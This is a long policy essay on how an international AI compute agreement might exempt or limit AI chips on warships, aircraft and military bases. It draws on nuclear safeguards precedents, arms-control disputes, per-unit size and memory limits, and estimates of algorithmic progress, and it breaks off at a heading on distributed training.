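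The other 21 signatories pointed to Article III, under which all weapons of the listed types in the area counted, with a few exceptions such as museum pieces and equipment awaiting export. Naval infantry was not among the exceptions. The disputed units held 933 tanks, 1,725 armored combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. The tanks alone were about 7 percent of the 13,150 the Soviet Union could keep.

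The Bush administration refused to send the treaty to the Senate while the dispute lasted. The dispute ended on June 14, 1991, at a special conference in Vienna, where the Soviet Union made a legally binding statement. Under the statement, it could leave the weapons with the naval units but had to cut its other forces by the same numbers, so that its total stayed within the limits.

The other 21 states had a strong case because Article III counted weapons by type and location, regardless of who commanded them. Had the treaty explicitly exempted "naval forces", the Soviet claim would have been correct, and the other states would have had to make concessions to get it withdrawn. The settlement also left the Soviet Union free to organize its forces as it liked, since relabeling units no longer allowed it more tanks. An AI agreement could similarly exempt a ship's chips from the rule on location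 while still counting them toward a national total.

To prevent this kind of maneuver, Article V of the MIRI draft forbids states to "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" in order to escape the rule on covered clusters. The clause is weak because it depends on a state's intent. The Soviet Union could say that it wanted to defend its coast, and a navy that spread a data center's chips over fifty ships after signing could say that the ships needed them.

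### Exempting platforms, or small sets of chips

An exemption by platform would list the platforms that may carry chips, such as warships, military aircraft, armored vehicles and satellites. It is narrower than a blanket exemption and leaves fixed military data centers under the rule. Maritime powers would like it, but armies that rely on command posts and forward bases would get less from it unless the list also included temporary sites, which are much harder to distinguish from permanent ones.

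Inspectors could not see inside an exempt ship, so the definition of an exempt ship would be the only safeguard against abuse. The law of the sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries their external markings, and has a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. A navy could make a barge full of AI chips meet that definition by adding markings, an officer and a small crew, while an uncrewed vessel used to hunt submarines might not meet it. Satellites raise the same problem, since an orbital data center and an imaging satellite are both spacecraft. A list of exempt platforms therefore needs a limit on what each platform may carry, and once the agreement has that limit, the list adds little.

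The MIRI draft already uses an exemption by size, which covers any set of chips at or below 16 H100-equivalents, whoever owns it. This form has a political advantage that the draft does not mention. A navy would not have to ask for special treatment, explain what its chips are for or admit which ships have them, because a university or a small company would have the same right. Few governments could call that unfair, although those with large fleets would gain more from it.

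A size rule limits the computing power of each unit but not the number of units. One destroyer with a server is of little concern, but a state with several hundred ships, aircraft and bases could hold a good deal of computing power with no single unit over the limit. States would be likely to abuse the rule by splitting a large cluster into exempt pieces and later rejoining them, physically or over a network. The rule also doesn't work for a unit with a real need for more than the limit, such as a carrier that processes sensor data for a whole task group. To cover such units, the drafter would have to raise the limit for everyone or add a second form of exemption for the few large cases.

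### Temporary release on notice

Nuclear law has a procedure for large cases. INFCIRC/153, an IAEA document from the early 1970s, is the model for safeguards agreements with states that have no nuclear weapons. Paragraph 14 lets such a state take nuclear material out of safeguards for a military use that the NPT does not prohibit. The drafters had in mind fuel for submarine reactors. The table lists the steps as Rockwood sets them out, with a possible version for chips.

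| Step | Submarine fuel under paragraph 14 | Possible version for a ship's AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The state tells the IAEA about the activity and makes clear that it has not promised to keep this material for peaceful use | The state identifies the chips by serial number and confirms that no supplier's terms forbid military use |
| Promise | The material will not go into nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosives | The chips will not do banned or unreported training |
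| Arrangement | State and IAEA agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances without safeguards | State and Technical Body agree on the period, for instance from loading the chips aboard to landing them |
| Reporting | The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the material, and of any exports | The state reports the number and type of chips released, and any that go to an ally |
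| Return | Safeguards resume as soon as the material goes back into a peaceful activity | Monitoring resumes when the chips come ashore |
| Limits on the inspectors | The IAEA agrees promptly and neither approves the military activity nor learns classified details of it | The Technical Body does not approve the mission or learn the ship's position |

The limits on the inspectors were deliberate, as Mayhew (2023) shows from the negotiating records in *Six Questions on Naval Nuclear Propulsion and IAEA Safeguards*. The IAEA's first draft required approval from its Board of Governors, the 35 member states that oversee its work, for military uses such as naval propulsion. The negotiating committee objected that the NPT did not forbid such uses, so no state should be able to block a use just because it disliked it.

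The MIRI draft is much stricter. The United States and China can each veto the Technical Body's decisions, so if the transfer clause covers a ship's departure, either country could keep the chips on the other's destroyers in port, which neither navy would accept. A clause modeled on paragraph 14 would solve this problem, but the inspectorate could then settle only the timing and paperwork, and could not refuse the use.

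The model agreement leaves the Board's role unclear. In 1978 Australia asked the IAEA whether the Board would consider any use of the paragraph. The director general replied that the agency must report every case to the Board, which would then "take the appropriate action". Rockwood thinks this reply makes the legal argument about Board approval somewhat moot. According to Mayhew, the director general may consult the Board but does not have to. Under either view, it is unclear what the Board could do about an arrangement it disliked.

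Canada came closest to using paragraph 14 in the twentieth century. In the late 1980s it wanted to send Canadian uranium to a nuclear-weapon state, which would enrich it, make it into fuel and return it inside a reactor. One Canadian option would have ended safeguards before the uranium left Canada. The IAEA's staff wanted the release from safeguards to come as late as possible, after the finished fuel or reactor had arrived in Canada. Canada also considered a direct deal between the two militaries that would have bypassed paragraph 14, and then abandoned the project.

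The point at which chips are released from monitoring would matter as much as it does for nuclear material. Release could come when the factory ships a chip to a defense contractor, when the chip reaches a naval depot, or when the crew installs it. The earlier the release, the more spares would sit in unmonitored warehouses. The negotiators of the model agreement sensibly agreed that transport, storage and enrichment are not military activities in themselves, so nuclear material stays under safeguards during all of them. They also changed their draft so that material assigned to the armed forces from the moment of production would still need an arrangement. Chips would need the same provision, or a state could bypass the arrangement by setting up a production line that supplied only its navy.

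### Australia, Brazil and the charge of a loophole

The first real tests of the procedure are under way. Under AUKUS, a partnership with Britain and the United States announced in 2021, Australia plans to replace six diesel submarines with eight conventionally armed, nuclear-powered ones. Australia and the IAEA were still negotiating an arrangement in June 2026, according to *Agenda item 11* (2026), a statement from the Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna. Inspectors had visited sites connected with the program and taken environmental samples. The two sides had not reached an arrangement by September 10, when Britain spoke for the three partners at the Board. The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026* (2026) says that any arrangement will go to the Board "for appropriate action", the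 phrase from 1978.

Brazil is building its own submarine under a different safeguards agreement, which it shares with Argentina and which covers all nuclear activities, including military ones. The two countries regard propulsion as a peaceful use. Article 13 of their agreement therefore provides for "special procedures" while the fuel is in use, whereas paragraph 14 provides for the "non-application" of safeguards. The practical difference may be small, since under either provision the IAEA has no right to approve the activity or see classified details. Rockwood stresses that Brazil cannot put material out of inspectors' reach just by assigning it to the submarine. It must first declare the material and reach an agreement.

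Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted to open talks (IAEA, 2024), and those talks were still going on in May 2026. Brazil's ambassador told the NPT review conference that the submarine would use low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for bombs without further enrichment, and that there should be no single template for all countries (Delegation of Brazil, *Statement by the Permanent Representative of Brazil to the Conference on Disarmament*, 2026). In November, the Board took up naval propulsion in Australia, Brazil and South Korea as three separate items, according to the Australian mission's list of statements (*IAEA Board of Governors 2026*, 2026).

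Critics see this as a way around the NPT. Rauf (2022), a former IAEA official who studied the Canadian plan in the 1980s, calls the exemption a "loop hole" and wants the treaty's members to close it. China has campaigned against AUKUS in particular. A paper for a workshop it held in 2023, which the IAEA circulated, points out that inspectors have no experience of leaving material outside safeguards in this way. It estimates that the fuel would contain about two tonnes or more of weapons-grade uranium. Another critical paper, which the IAEA circulated in 2024, estimates four tonnes, enough for 160 nuclear explosives at 25 kilograms each. At that rate, two tonnes would be enough for 80.

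The AUKUS partners reply that the NPT's drafters foresaw naval reactors, that the treaty permits transfers of uranium at any level of enrichment if they are not for weapons, and that Australia will accept extra checks. They have told the Board that inspectors will be able to confirm at every stage of the submarines' lives that Australia has diverted no declared material and has no undeclared material. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda Item 11* (2026) asks for full consideration of the proliferation risks and notes Australia's commitment not to enrich uranium or make nuclear fuel, but takes no side on whether the plan is wise.

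The partners have the stronger legal argument, since the negotiating records that Mayhew cites name naval propulsion as a permitted use. The critics are more persuasive about the content of Paragraph 14, which leaves nearly everything that matters to an arrangement, and no state has completed one in more than fifty years. InDepthNews argues that the first two arrangements will set the pattern for later applicants such as Japan and South Korea. This is already a practical concern because South Korea is now on the Board's agenda. Rauf (2026) recalls that the IAEA once found that South Korea had enriched uranium and separated plutonium without reporting it.

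The partners and China also disagree about who should take part in the negotiations. The partners insist that a state may negotiate with the IAEA in confidence. China wants talks among governments, and repeated that request in a 2025 paper that the IAEA circulated. An AI agreement would probably face the same dispute, because a navy will not want to explain its computers to rival governments, which will not trust terms they cannot read.

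Drafters of an AI agreement also have less time to settle the terms of an exemption. Australia's talks have lasted about five years. If the computation needed for a given level of ability keeps falling by a factor of three a year, as in the estimate that MIRI cites, a fixed set of chips would be about 240 times as effective for training after five years. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to stop that trend, but they may fail, so the main terms of release should be in the agreement from the start.

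Navies with planned deployments could probably accept release on notice. Submarine forces would resist giving notice before each voyage, because the request would reveal that a boat was about to sail. The nuclear procedure avoids this by covering a program, with notice given years in advance. A chip clause could likewise release a ship's computers for their whole service life, but then the release would be temporary in name only. Outsiders would not see what the chips did during the release. A ship with 100 H100-equivalents could perform about 2 × 10^24 FLOP on an eight-month deployment, which is twice the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold.

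### Keeping the chips covered, with lighter checks

The MIRI draft deals with sensitive hardware in paragraph 5 of Article VII, under which the Technical Body would vary its methods for each covered cluster according to how likely it is to be used for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. A sensitive site might have more automated instruments, less physical access for foreign inspectors, and stricter security rules for those admitted. Inspectors would still have to establish that nobody was using the site for dangerous AI work.

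Scher and colleagues propose this to make the agreement more acceptable to militaries and intelligence agencies, but they admit that it could also damage the agreement if states see it as unfair. They do not pursue the point, but smaller states would have reason to complain. The United States and China would control the body that decides which sites are sensitive, and they could treat each other's forces leniently while foreign inspectors lived beside a smaller state's only large data center. States have made a similar complaint about the NPT for decades. In the same May statement in which it defended its submarine, Brazil argued that nonproliferation efforts cannot last unless nuclear-armed states are committed to disarming.

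A drafter could reduce the unfairness by tying the lighter checks to published criteria, such as the cluster's size and whether it is aboard a commissioned ship, and applying the criteria to every member. That would also limit the most likely abuse, which is members calling everything sensitive. The clause would still need an amendment to cover ships, since it applies only at declared facilities.

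How much the lighter checks would miss depends on instruments that mostly do not exist yet. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, judges that five years of serious effort could make rules on computing in data centers verifiable. For rules on AI-enabled weapons, it expects verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited" over the same period, for both political and technical reasons. That pessimism applies only partly here, because it concerns detailed rules on how weapons behave, and a rule on how many chips a ship carries would require much less checking. But the paper also recommends keeping AI hardware away from sensitive sites where possible, which cannot be done for hardware on a warship.

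Of the six forms, this one leaves the least unmonitored while still letting the ship sail with its chips. Navies would also find it the most intrusive in daily use, because they would have someone else's instrument aboard. The United States and China might accept it if each thought the other had more to hide.

### Where chips differ from uranium

The nuclear precedent is useful for procedure, but it relies on a physical barrier to diversion that has no counterpart in computing. Paragraph 14 applies only while the material is in the permitted activity, and reactor fuel is hard to remove from that activity. The AUKUS partners plan to supply the fuel inside welded power units that last as long as the submarine. To make a bomb, Australia would have to take a submarine out of service, cut the reactor open, and separate the uranium in a plant that it has promised not to build. This would take a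 long time, and others would have a fair chance of noticing.

A crew can switch a chip from sorting sonar recordings to training a model by loading different software. The switch takes minutes, is just as easy to reverse, and can't be seen by cameras or satellites. A promise about how chips will be used therefore gives much less assurance than the same promise about fuel. An exemption for "sonar processing" or "defensive use" would in effect allow any use the chips are capable of.

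Returning chips to monitoring is also a weaker safeguard than returning nuclear fuel. When fuel comes back, inspectors can compare its quantity and composition with the state's reports and look for a shortfall. Chips come back complete whatever they were used for, so there is no shortfall to find. Illegal training produces a file, and a model with 10 billion parameters takes up about 20 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The crew could send the file ashore months before the ship docked, and putting the chips back in a declared facility would not recover it.

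The comparison favors chips in one respect, because a small set of them is much less dangerous than a single submarine core, as long as it stays small and works alone. If the four tonnes of uranium in the 2024 paper cover all eight Australian submarines, each boat will carry enough for about 20 bombs. A ship's chips, at the MIRI draft's size limit, would have to run without interruption for two years to reach the Strict Threshold.

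Size is a better basis for the main exemption than ownership, platform or purpose, because an inspector can count chips without knowing what software they run, and a transfer from the army to the navy does not change the count. Most deployed units with published figures would qualify. For the few that would not, it is safer to keep them under the agreement with lighter checks, because releasing them from coverage on notice would allow enough unobserved time for training on large clusters. If navies refuse monitoring instruments aboard and will accept only a release, it should begin when the chips are installed on the ship, and the chips should count toward the state's total while they are away.

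## Setting a size limit for a single ship, aircraft, vehicle or base

An exemption based on size needs a numerical limit. The MIRI draft uses 16 H100-equivalents, mostly for reasons that concern private owners and hidden data centers, so a negotiator writing a rule for warships has to check which reasons still apply at sea.

### Where the figure of 16 comes from

The main reason is training time. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and Scher and colleagues assume that a training run gets half of that, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then perform

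16 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

At that rate, 10^22 FLOP take 7.3 days and 10^24 FLOP take two years, so someone with 16 undeclared chips could reach the Monitored Threshold but would find the Strict Threshold somewhat impractical. The draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models is more of a concern. A ship with 16 H100s could reach that limit in 73 days, much less than the eight months HMS Prince of Wales was away.

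The table extends the calculation to other numbers of H100s and gives the drafters' view of how hard a cluster of each size would be to find.

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Quite difficult |
| 8 | 15 days | 4 years | Quite difficult |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Quite difficult |
| 64 | 44 hours | 6 months | Quite difficult |
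| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Starts to become difficult |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Easy |

The drafters did not set the limit below 16 H100s, partly because smaller clusters are even harder to find. They also wanted to avoid restricting hobbyists, few of whom would spend the $500,000 that 16 H100s cost in 2025. Even the limit of 16 is a compromise, since MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* says that inspectors probably cannot reliably monitor clusters of that size.

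Neither consideration matters much for a navy. It can afford the chips, and its rivals already know that its destroyers exist, so inspectors only need to establish how many chips are aboard. The case for a limit of 16 chips on a warship therefore depends almost entirely on training time.

A ship with 16 H100s needs 730 days to reach the Strict Threshold, and a run that long could make sense for someone evading the rules. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates the longest run worth starting. Very long runs are normally a mistake because someone who starts later with better chips and software will overtake them. At current rates of progress, the limit is about four and a half months. The agreement would slow progress, and Rahman assumes that hardware would then improve by 6 percent a year and software by 50 percent, while budgets would grow by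 3 percent. Under those assumptions, the limit rises to 740 days, 10 more than the ship needs.

The limit therefore has almost no margin in theory, but it has some in practice, because the chips would have to run without a break through port visits and maintenance and could not process sonar data in the meantime. MIRI adds that a 730-day run would be unprecedented and that someone might notice it. A navy that wanted to cheat alone would do better to use a hidden building ashore.

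### The cases for 8 and for 64

Lowering the limit to 8 H100-equivalents, an option that the drafters keep open, would double every training time. A ship at the limit would then need four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and it could still carry one standard server with eight H100s. The best objection to the change is that the delay would be short-lived. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the benefit of halving the limit is gone in less than eight months. The usual objection, that authorities would have more small clusters to find, is weak for warships.

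The argument for a 64-chip limit rests on a different view of what is dangerous. By late 2025 the largest training runs had used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and no catastrophe had followed. Suppose an agreement only had to stop a small cluster from matching such a run within 50 years. If better algorithms cut the computation needed tenfold, 64 chips running at half the H100's 16-bit rate would take about 50 years. An aircraft carrier could use that many chips, but most ships would never come near the limit.

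The technical part of the reply is that training in 8-bit numbers cuts the 50 years to 25, and that a tenfold gain in efficiency takes only about two years if efficiency triples each year. But the main disagreement is about the Strict Threshold. Sixty-four H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in six months, which is shorter than a long deployment, so a limit of 64 is inconsistent with that threshold.

MIRI defends the low threshold by arguing that nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would take, and compares the situation to driving through fog toward a cliff. It also expects models trained with 10^24 FLOP to be more capable by the time an agreement takes effect. Someone who finds this too cautious should first argue for a higher threshold, since that would lead to a higher unit limit. A navy that accepts the threshold but wants 64 chips on a carrier is asking for a covered cluster at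 sea, with some form of monitoring.

### How the number format changes the count

Scher and colleagues favor numerical caps because they prevent disputes over wording, and cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But a numerical cap can still lead to disputes over measurement. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about how to estimate an explosion's size from seismic waves, and the treaty entered into force only in 1990, after they had agreed on how to verify compliance.

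For chips, the equivalent dispute would be about number formats. Unlike the H100, NVIDIA's newer B300 does not score the same in every format. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* lists 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second without sparsity, 50% more than the previous B200, but the same 16-bit and 8-bit rates. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, NVIDIA redesigned the chip's arithmetic units for 4-bit work at the expense of some other formats. Chipmakers are responding to demand for low precision, which makes trained models cheaper to run.

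A server with eight B300s can therefore have very different scores.

| Format used for eight B300s | Quadrillion operations a second | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit whole numbers | 3 | 1.5 |
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 18 | 18 |
| 8-bit with fractions, without sparsity | 36 | 18 |
| 4-bit, without sparsity | 108 | 27 |
| 4-bit, with sparsity | 144 | 36 |

The draft's formula does not specify a number format. The server counts as 27 H100-equivalents by its highest score without sparsity, and it would exceed the limit even if it counted as 18. NVIDIA's *DGX B300* lists 2.1 terabytes of memory for the server, well above the 1,280 gigabytes the draft allows. A state that insisted on measuring performance with 8-bit whole numbers could claim that ten such servers stayed within the computing limit.

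The number format also affects the two-year estimate. The unit limit counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, but the training thresholds count it as a whole operation. Chips worth 16 H100-equivalents that train entirely in 4-bit numbers, at the same 50 percent utilization, would reach 10^24 FLOP in one year. The eight-chip B300 server would take about seven months. These times are probably too short for now, because developers have less experience with 4-bit training than with 8-bit and usually keep some steps at higher precision. But if 4-bit training becomes normal, the limit will have to drop to 8 H100-equivalents to preserve the two years the drafters intended, which is a stronger argument for 8 than any in the draft's notes.

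### Why the limit also covers memory

The original limit applied only to computing rate. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* announced a second limit of 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory.

The memory limit is needed because some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. Fifty A100s, the generation before the H100, stay just under 16 H100-equivalents but hold 4,000 gigabytes. More memory lets a cluster train a larger model, which matters most when many small clusters work together. Rahman calculates that the limit cuts the largest model one exempt cluster could train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. That works out to about 14 bytes of memory per parameter for training. Running a finished model takes only one or two, so the limit restricts training much more than ordinary use.

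The next table shows how many chips of each type a ship could carry under each test, using each chip's highest score.

| Chip | H100-equivalents each | Memory each | Most allowed by computing rate | Most allowed by memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 80 GB | 16 | 16 |
| A100 | 0.32 | 80 GB | 50 | 16 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.61 | 128 GB | 26 | 10 |
| B200 | 2.3 | About 175 GB | 7 | 7 |
| B300 | 3.4 | 268 GB | 4 | 4 |
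| Jetson Thor | 0.26 | 128 GB | 61 | 10, if its memory counts |

The difference between the Huawei and NVIDIA chips in the table could cause trouble in negotiations. A ship with ten Ascend 910C chips would reach the memory limit with only 6 H100-equivalents of computing power, while a ship with American B200s could have nearly 16. China would probably ask for a higher memory limit, and the United States would find it hard to argue that a limit that happens to match an NVIDIA product is neutral.

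The result in the Jetson Thor row depends on what counts as accelerator memory. Suppose a ship carries a dozen of these robot computers, perhaps one for each camera mast and drone station. Together they have about 3 H100-equivalents of computing power. Their 1,536 gigabytes of memory exceed the limit by a fifth, but this is ordinary low-power memory that each AI processor shares with the rest of its computer. NVIDIA gives its speed as 273 gigabytes a second, and the B300's memory is about 29 times as fast.

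The draft's definition uses the term "accelerator memory", which could include the Thor's memory. MIRI's announcement uses "high-bandwidth memory", the stacked memory in data center chips, which would exclude the Thor's. Rahman also uses the narrower term and says that graphics farms with GDDR, the memory on ordinary graphics cards, would not have to register.

The narrow reading sensibly excludes the Thors, because the dozen working alone would need about ten years to reach the Strict Threshold, too long to justify sending inspectors aboard. But it also excludes the RTX PRO 6000, the graphics card that Systel's Warhorse server probably uses. A ship could carry about 30 of these cards, with nearly 3,000 gigabytes of fairly fast memory in total, before reaching the computing limit. A better rule would count any memory that an AI processor can read faster than a stated speed, such as 1,000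 gigabytes a second. That would include the graphics cards and leave out the Thors, whatever manufacturers called their memory.

### What a ship at the limit could run

The size limit is useful to armed forces only if it allows the inference they need. A demanding test is whether it allows them to run the largest open models, which anyone can download and use without a connection to the developer. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models (the files that hold their parameters) at around one terabyte, the size of a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits per parameter. A model of that size would fit in the memory of 16 H100s on a ship.

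The remaining 280 gigabytes would have to hold the model's working data for each conversation and any models for sonar or camera images. That might be barely enough on a busy carrier. Storing the parameters in 4 bits would free another 500 gigabytes but usually make the model's output somewhat worse. If the limits dropped to 8 H100s and 640 gigabytes, a ship could run such a model only by storing it in 4 bits.

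Somewhat smaller models fit easily. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model with 400 billion parameters that uses only 13 billion of them for each token. At 8 bits it takes up 400 gigabytes, which leaves plenty of room in one server with eight H100s. Using so few parameters also makes it fast. Even at 5 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, 16 H100s could produce about 30,000 tokens, or more than twenty 1,000-word answers, each second. A crew of 1,600 could hardly read that much, although AI agents working in the background could use it all.

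The limit thus allows nearly all the language work that forces have described in public, and drone guidance needs far less. The needs of sonar analysis are harder to judge because navies do not publish them. A navy that says a limit of 16 is too low for sonar should have to show the inspectorate its memory and speed requirements. It could do so without revealing what the system detects.

A limit that allows this much inference cannot stop a crew from running a dangerous model that someone else has trained. Barnett points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. If a catastrophically dangerous model existed, governments would have to monitor even small clusters capable of running it, and they could not confirm that every copy was gone. The exemption for ships would then have to end or shrink drastically. A limit of 16 makes sense only if the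 agreement takes effect before anyone trains such a model.

### Chip, rack, hull, airfield or task group

A limit of 16 H100-equivalents can be strict or generous depending on what it applies to. A limit for each chip would be the easiest to write, but it would let a ship carry any number of chips. A limit for each rack would likewise let it carry any number of racks. The draft avoids this problem by treating chips in the same physical place as one cluster, but it does not define what counts as the same place.

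For ships, the hull is the natural boundary, because each ship has its own name and commander and nobody can secretly divide it into two. But some ships carry other vehicles. If each of 30 aircraft on a carrier held a small server worth half an H100, the aircraft would add 15 H100-equivalents. Counting them only while they were aboard would make the carrier's compliance change with every launch. Counting each aircraft separately would be simpler, on the condition that nobody connects its server to the ship's AI work, but inspectors would need a way to check this.

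An airfield lacks the clear physical boundary of a ship, and a forward base may spread over several kilometers. Negotiators could define a base by its perimeter fence, but a commander could then put up a second fence and claim a second allowance. Requiring a minimum distance between separate sites would help prevent this. Compute on visiting aircraft should count toward their home base's limit; otherwise, a squadron refueling overnight could put its host base in violation.

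Navies might prefer a limit for each task group because they could then put most of the hardware on the flagship. But in a group of ten ships, the flagship could hold 160 H100-equivalents and reach the Strict Threshold in 73 days. The limit should therefore apply to each ship. A limit on single units does not settle whether ships that each comply could train a model together over a network.

Small devices also need a rule. A hundred armored vehicles parked together, each with half an H100 of compute, would count as a covered cluster. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, notes that an agreement with a compute threshold must specify which types of chip to track. The MIRI draft deliberately avoids a sharp definition of an AI chip so that manufacturers can't design around it, but this leaves it unclear which guidance computers are covered. One solution is to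 exempt devices below about 0.1 H100-equivalents as long as they remain installed in a weapon or vehicle. That would exempt the Jetson Orin modules in Russian drones but not the Jetson Thor.

A truck also probably doesn't need the same allowance as an aircraft carrier. Known hardware for vehicles and aircraft is around half an H100-equivalent, so a limit of 1 or 2 would cover most of them, while the limit for ships and bases could stay at 16. Since armies have many more vehicles than navies have ships, this would greatly reduce the computing power that could legally exist outside monitored sites. However, it would lose some of the political appeal of a single rule for everyone, and an aircraft that hunts submarines may need more than 2. Still, a lower limit for vehicles seems worth the added complexity.

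### Building up to the limit

States and companies tend to build up to a limit. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less from its tonnage limits. Japan, which wanted more destroyers than the treaty allowed, designed the Chidori class of torpedo boats to fit the exemption and gave them weapons suited to much larger ships. The boats were top-heavy, and one, the Tomozuru, capsized in a storm in 1934.

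Chip designers have more freedom than naval architects to design around a limit, as American export controls have shown. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded both a computing limit and a limit of 600 gigabytes a second on links to other chips. NVIDIA kept the computing rate of its A100 and H100 for AI work, reduced the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The United States closed this loophole a year later. By then Chinese companies had bought large numbers of the chips, and DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train its V3 model with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold.

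NVIDIA's next product for China, the H20, had a much lower computing rate but 96 gigabytes of fast memory. Under a limit on computing rate alone, a ship could carry 106 H20s, with more than 10,000 gigabytes of memory in total. The MIRI draft's memory limit reduces that to 13 chips. This works because the draft covers any cluster that exceeds either limit. The 2022 export rule applied only to chips that exceeded both of its limits, so NVIDIA could avoid it by changing only one feature.

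A manufacturer could exploit the draft's limits with existing chips. Seven B200s come to 15.9 H100-equivalents and about 1,225 gigabytes of memory, which is just within both limits. If a supplier sold a seven-chip naval server, many ships would probably carry one even if they didn't need all of its capacity, because the rest might be useful later and would be allowed.

Armed forces can also divide an activity to stay under a limit. The Vienna Document, a set of European transparency rules for military activities, requires states to invite observers to an exercise with at least 13,000 troops. Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 for their exercise Zapad 2017. NATO governments thought the true number was far higher, because Russia held related exercises at the same time and counted them separately. The rules apply to activities under a single operational command, so a state can reduce an exercise's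 official size by dividing its command. A state could split a forward base in two the same way, which is another reason to define a base by distance rather than by who commands it.

Size limits can still be useful. Japan's small torpedo boats were worse than real destroyers, and seven B200s are much less dangerous than a data center. But negotiators should choose a limit they could tolerate on every eligible ship, because they cannot assume that the typical ship will stay far below it. A total cap should then address the effect across a whole fleet.

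### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

A limit that is safe when states sign the agreement will become less safe as training methods improve. The MIRI draft uses a 2024 estimate that these methods become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, 16 H100s could do after one year what 48 can do today, and a single H100 could do after two and a half years what 16 can do today. To give the same protection, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about 5 after one year and to less than 2 after two.

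Newer estimates vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, from October 2026, still uses a figure close to threefold a year for training, but that figure is based on models released between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, based on a 2024 study. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is about tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. His estimate includes the later stages of training, which older estimates mostly leave out.

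MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest figures. It finds that, for models released between 2023 and 2025, the computation needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. Matching an existing level is easier than reaching a new one, partly because developers can train on the older model's answers. The method also fits trends to very few models, which Ho warns can produce wild results. MIRI expects only about a twentyfold reduction over the following year, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to two-hundredfold.

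There is also some evidence that small clusters gain less from algorithmic progress than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One was the switch to transformers, the design behind current language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In one comparison, the transformer needed about 6 times less computation than the older design in a run of 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less in a run of 3 × 10^16. According to Ho, the results imply a gain of about 2.2 times a year at 10^23 FLOP, roughly the scale that a ship could reach in a deployment.

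This is somewhat reassuring, but the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and everything above that is extrapolation. They also did not measure gains from better data, which Ho thinks account for much of the recent progress. A ship could receive better data as easily as any data center, since someone else would already have prepared it.

The table shows how long it would take at each rate for one H100 to match what 16 can do now.

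| Basis | Yearly gain in training efficiency | Time until one H100 matches 16 today |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman's assumption under the agreement | 1.5 times | 6.8 years |
| Scale-dependent estimate at 10^23 FLOP | 2.2 times | 3.5 years |
| MIRI draft's figure | 3 times | 2.5 years |
| Ho's best guess | 10 times | 1.2 years |
| MIRI's catch-up estimate | 16 to 60 times | 8 to 12 months |

At the faster rates, scheduled reductions would not help for long, because the limit would soon fall below one chip. The unit limit therefore depends on the agreement's restrictions on AI research. If those restrictions held progress to Rahman's 50 percent a year, the limit would have to halve about every 20 months, which is fast for a navy but not impossible.

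Armed forces could adapt to a falling limit because finished models are becoming cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance on standard tests has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Better algorithms account for about a factor of three, according to the October 2026 paper, and cheaper hardware and competition account for the rest. A ship could therefore do the same work with fewer chips each year. Its crew would not get the improvements they might have hoped for, but rivals would be under the same limit.

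Under the MIRI draft, any cut to the limit that lasts more than thirty days needs the consent of both the United States and China. Either navy would have a reason to object, so the limit would be hard to lower in time. It would be safer for the limit to fall on a published schedule unless both governments agree to hold it steady. Each reduction could apply to a ship at its next major maintenance period, with a final date for ships that postpone maintenance. Navies would then know years in advance how much hardware they could install, and no ship would fall out of compliance during a deployment.

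## Testing whether dispersed units could train a model together

Limiting how much compute each ship, aircraft or base may hold would not be effective if these units could pool their chips to train one model, because each could stay within its limit while together they trained something the agreement bans. Rahman concludes that sets of chips below the limit can jointly exceed proposed training thresholds. Whether armed forces could do this depends on how much data their units would have to exchange and over what links.

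### Why ordinary training needs fast links

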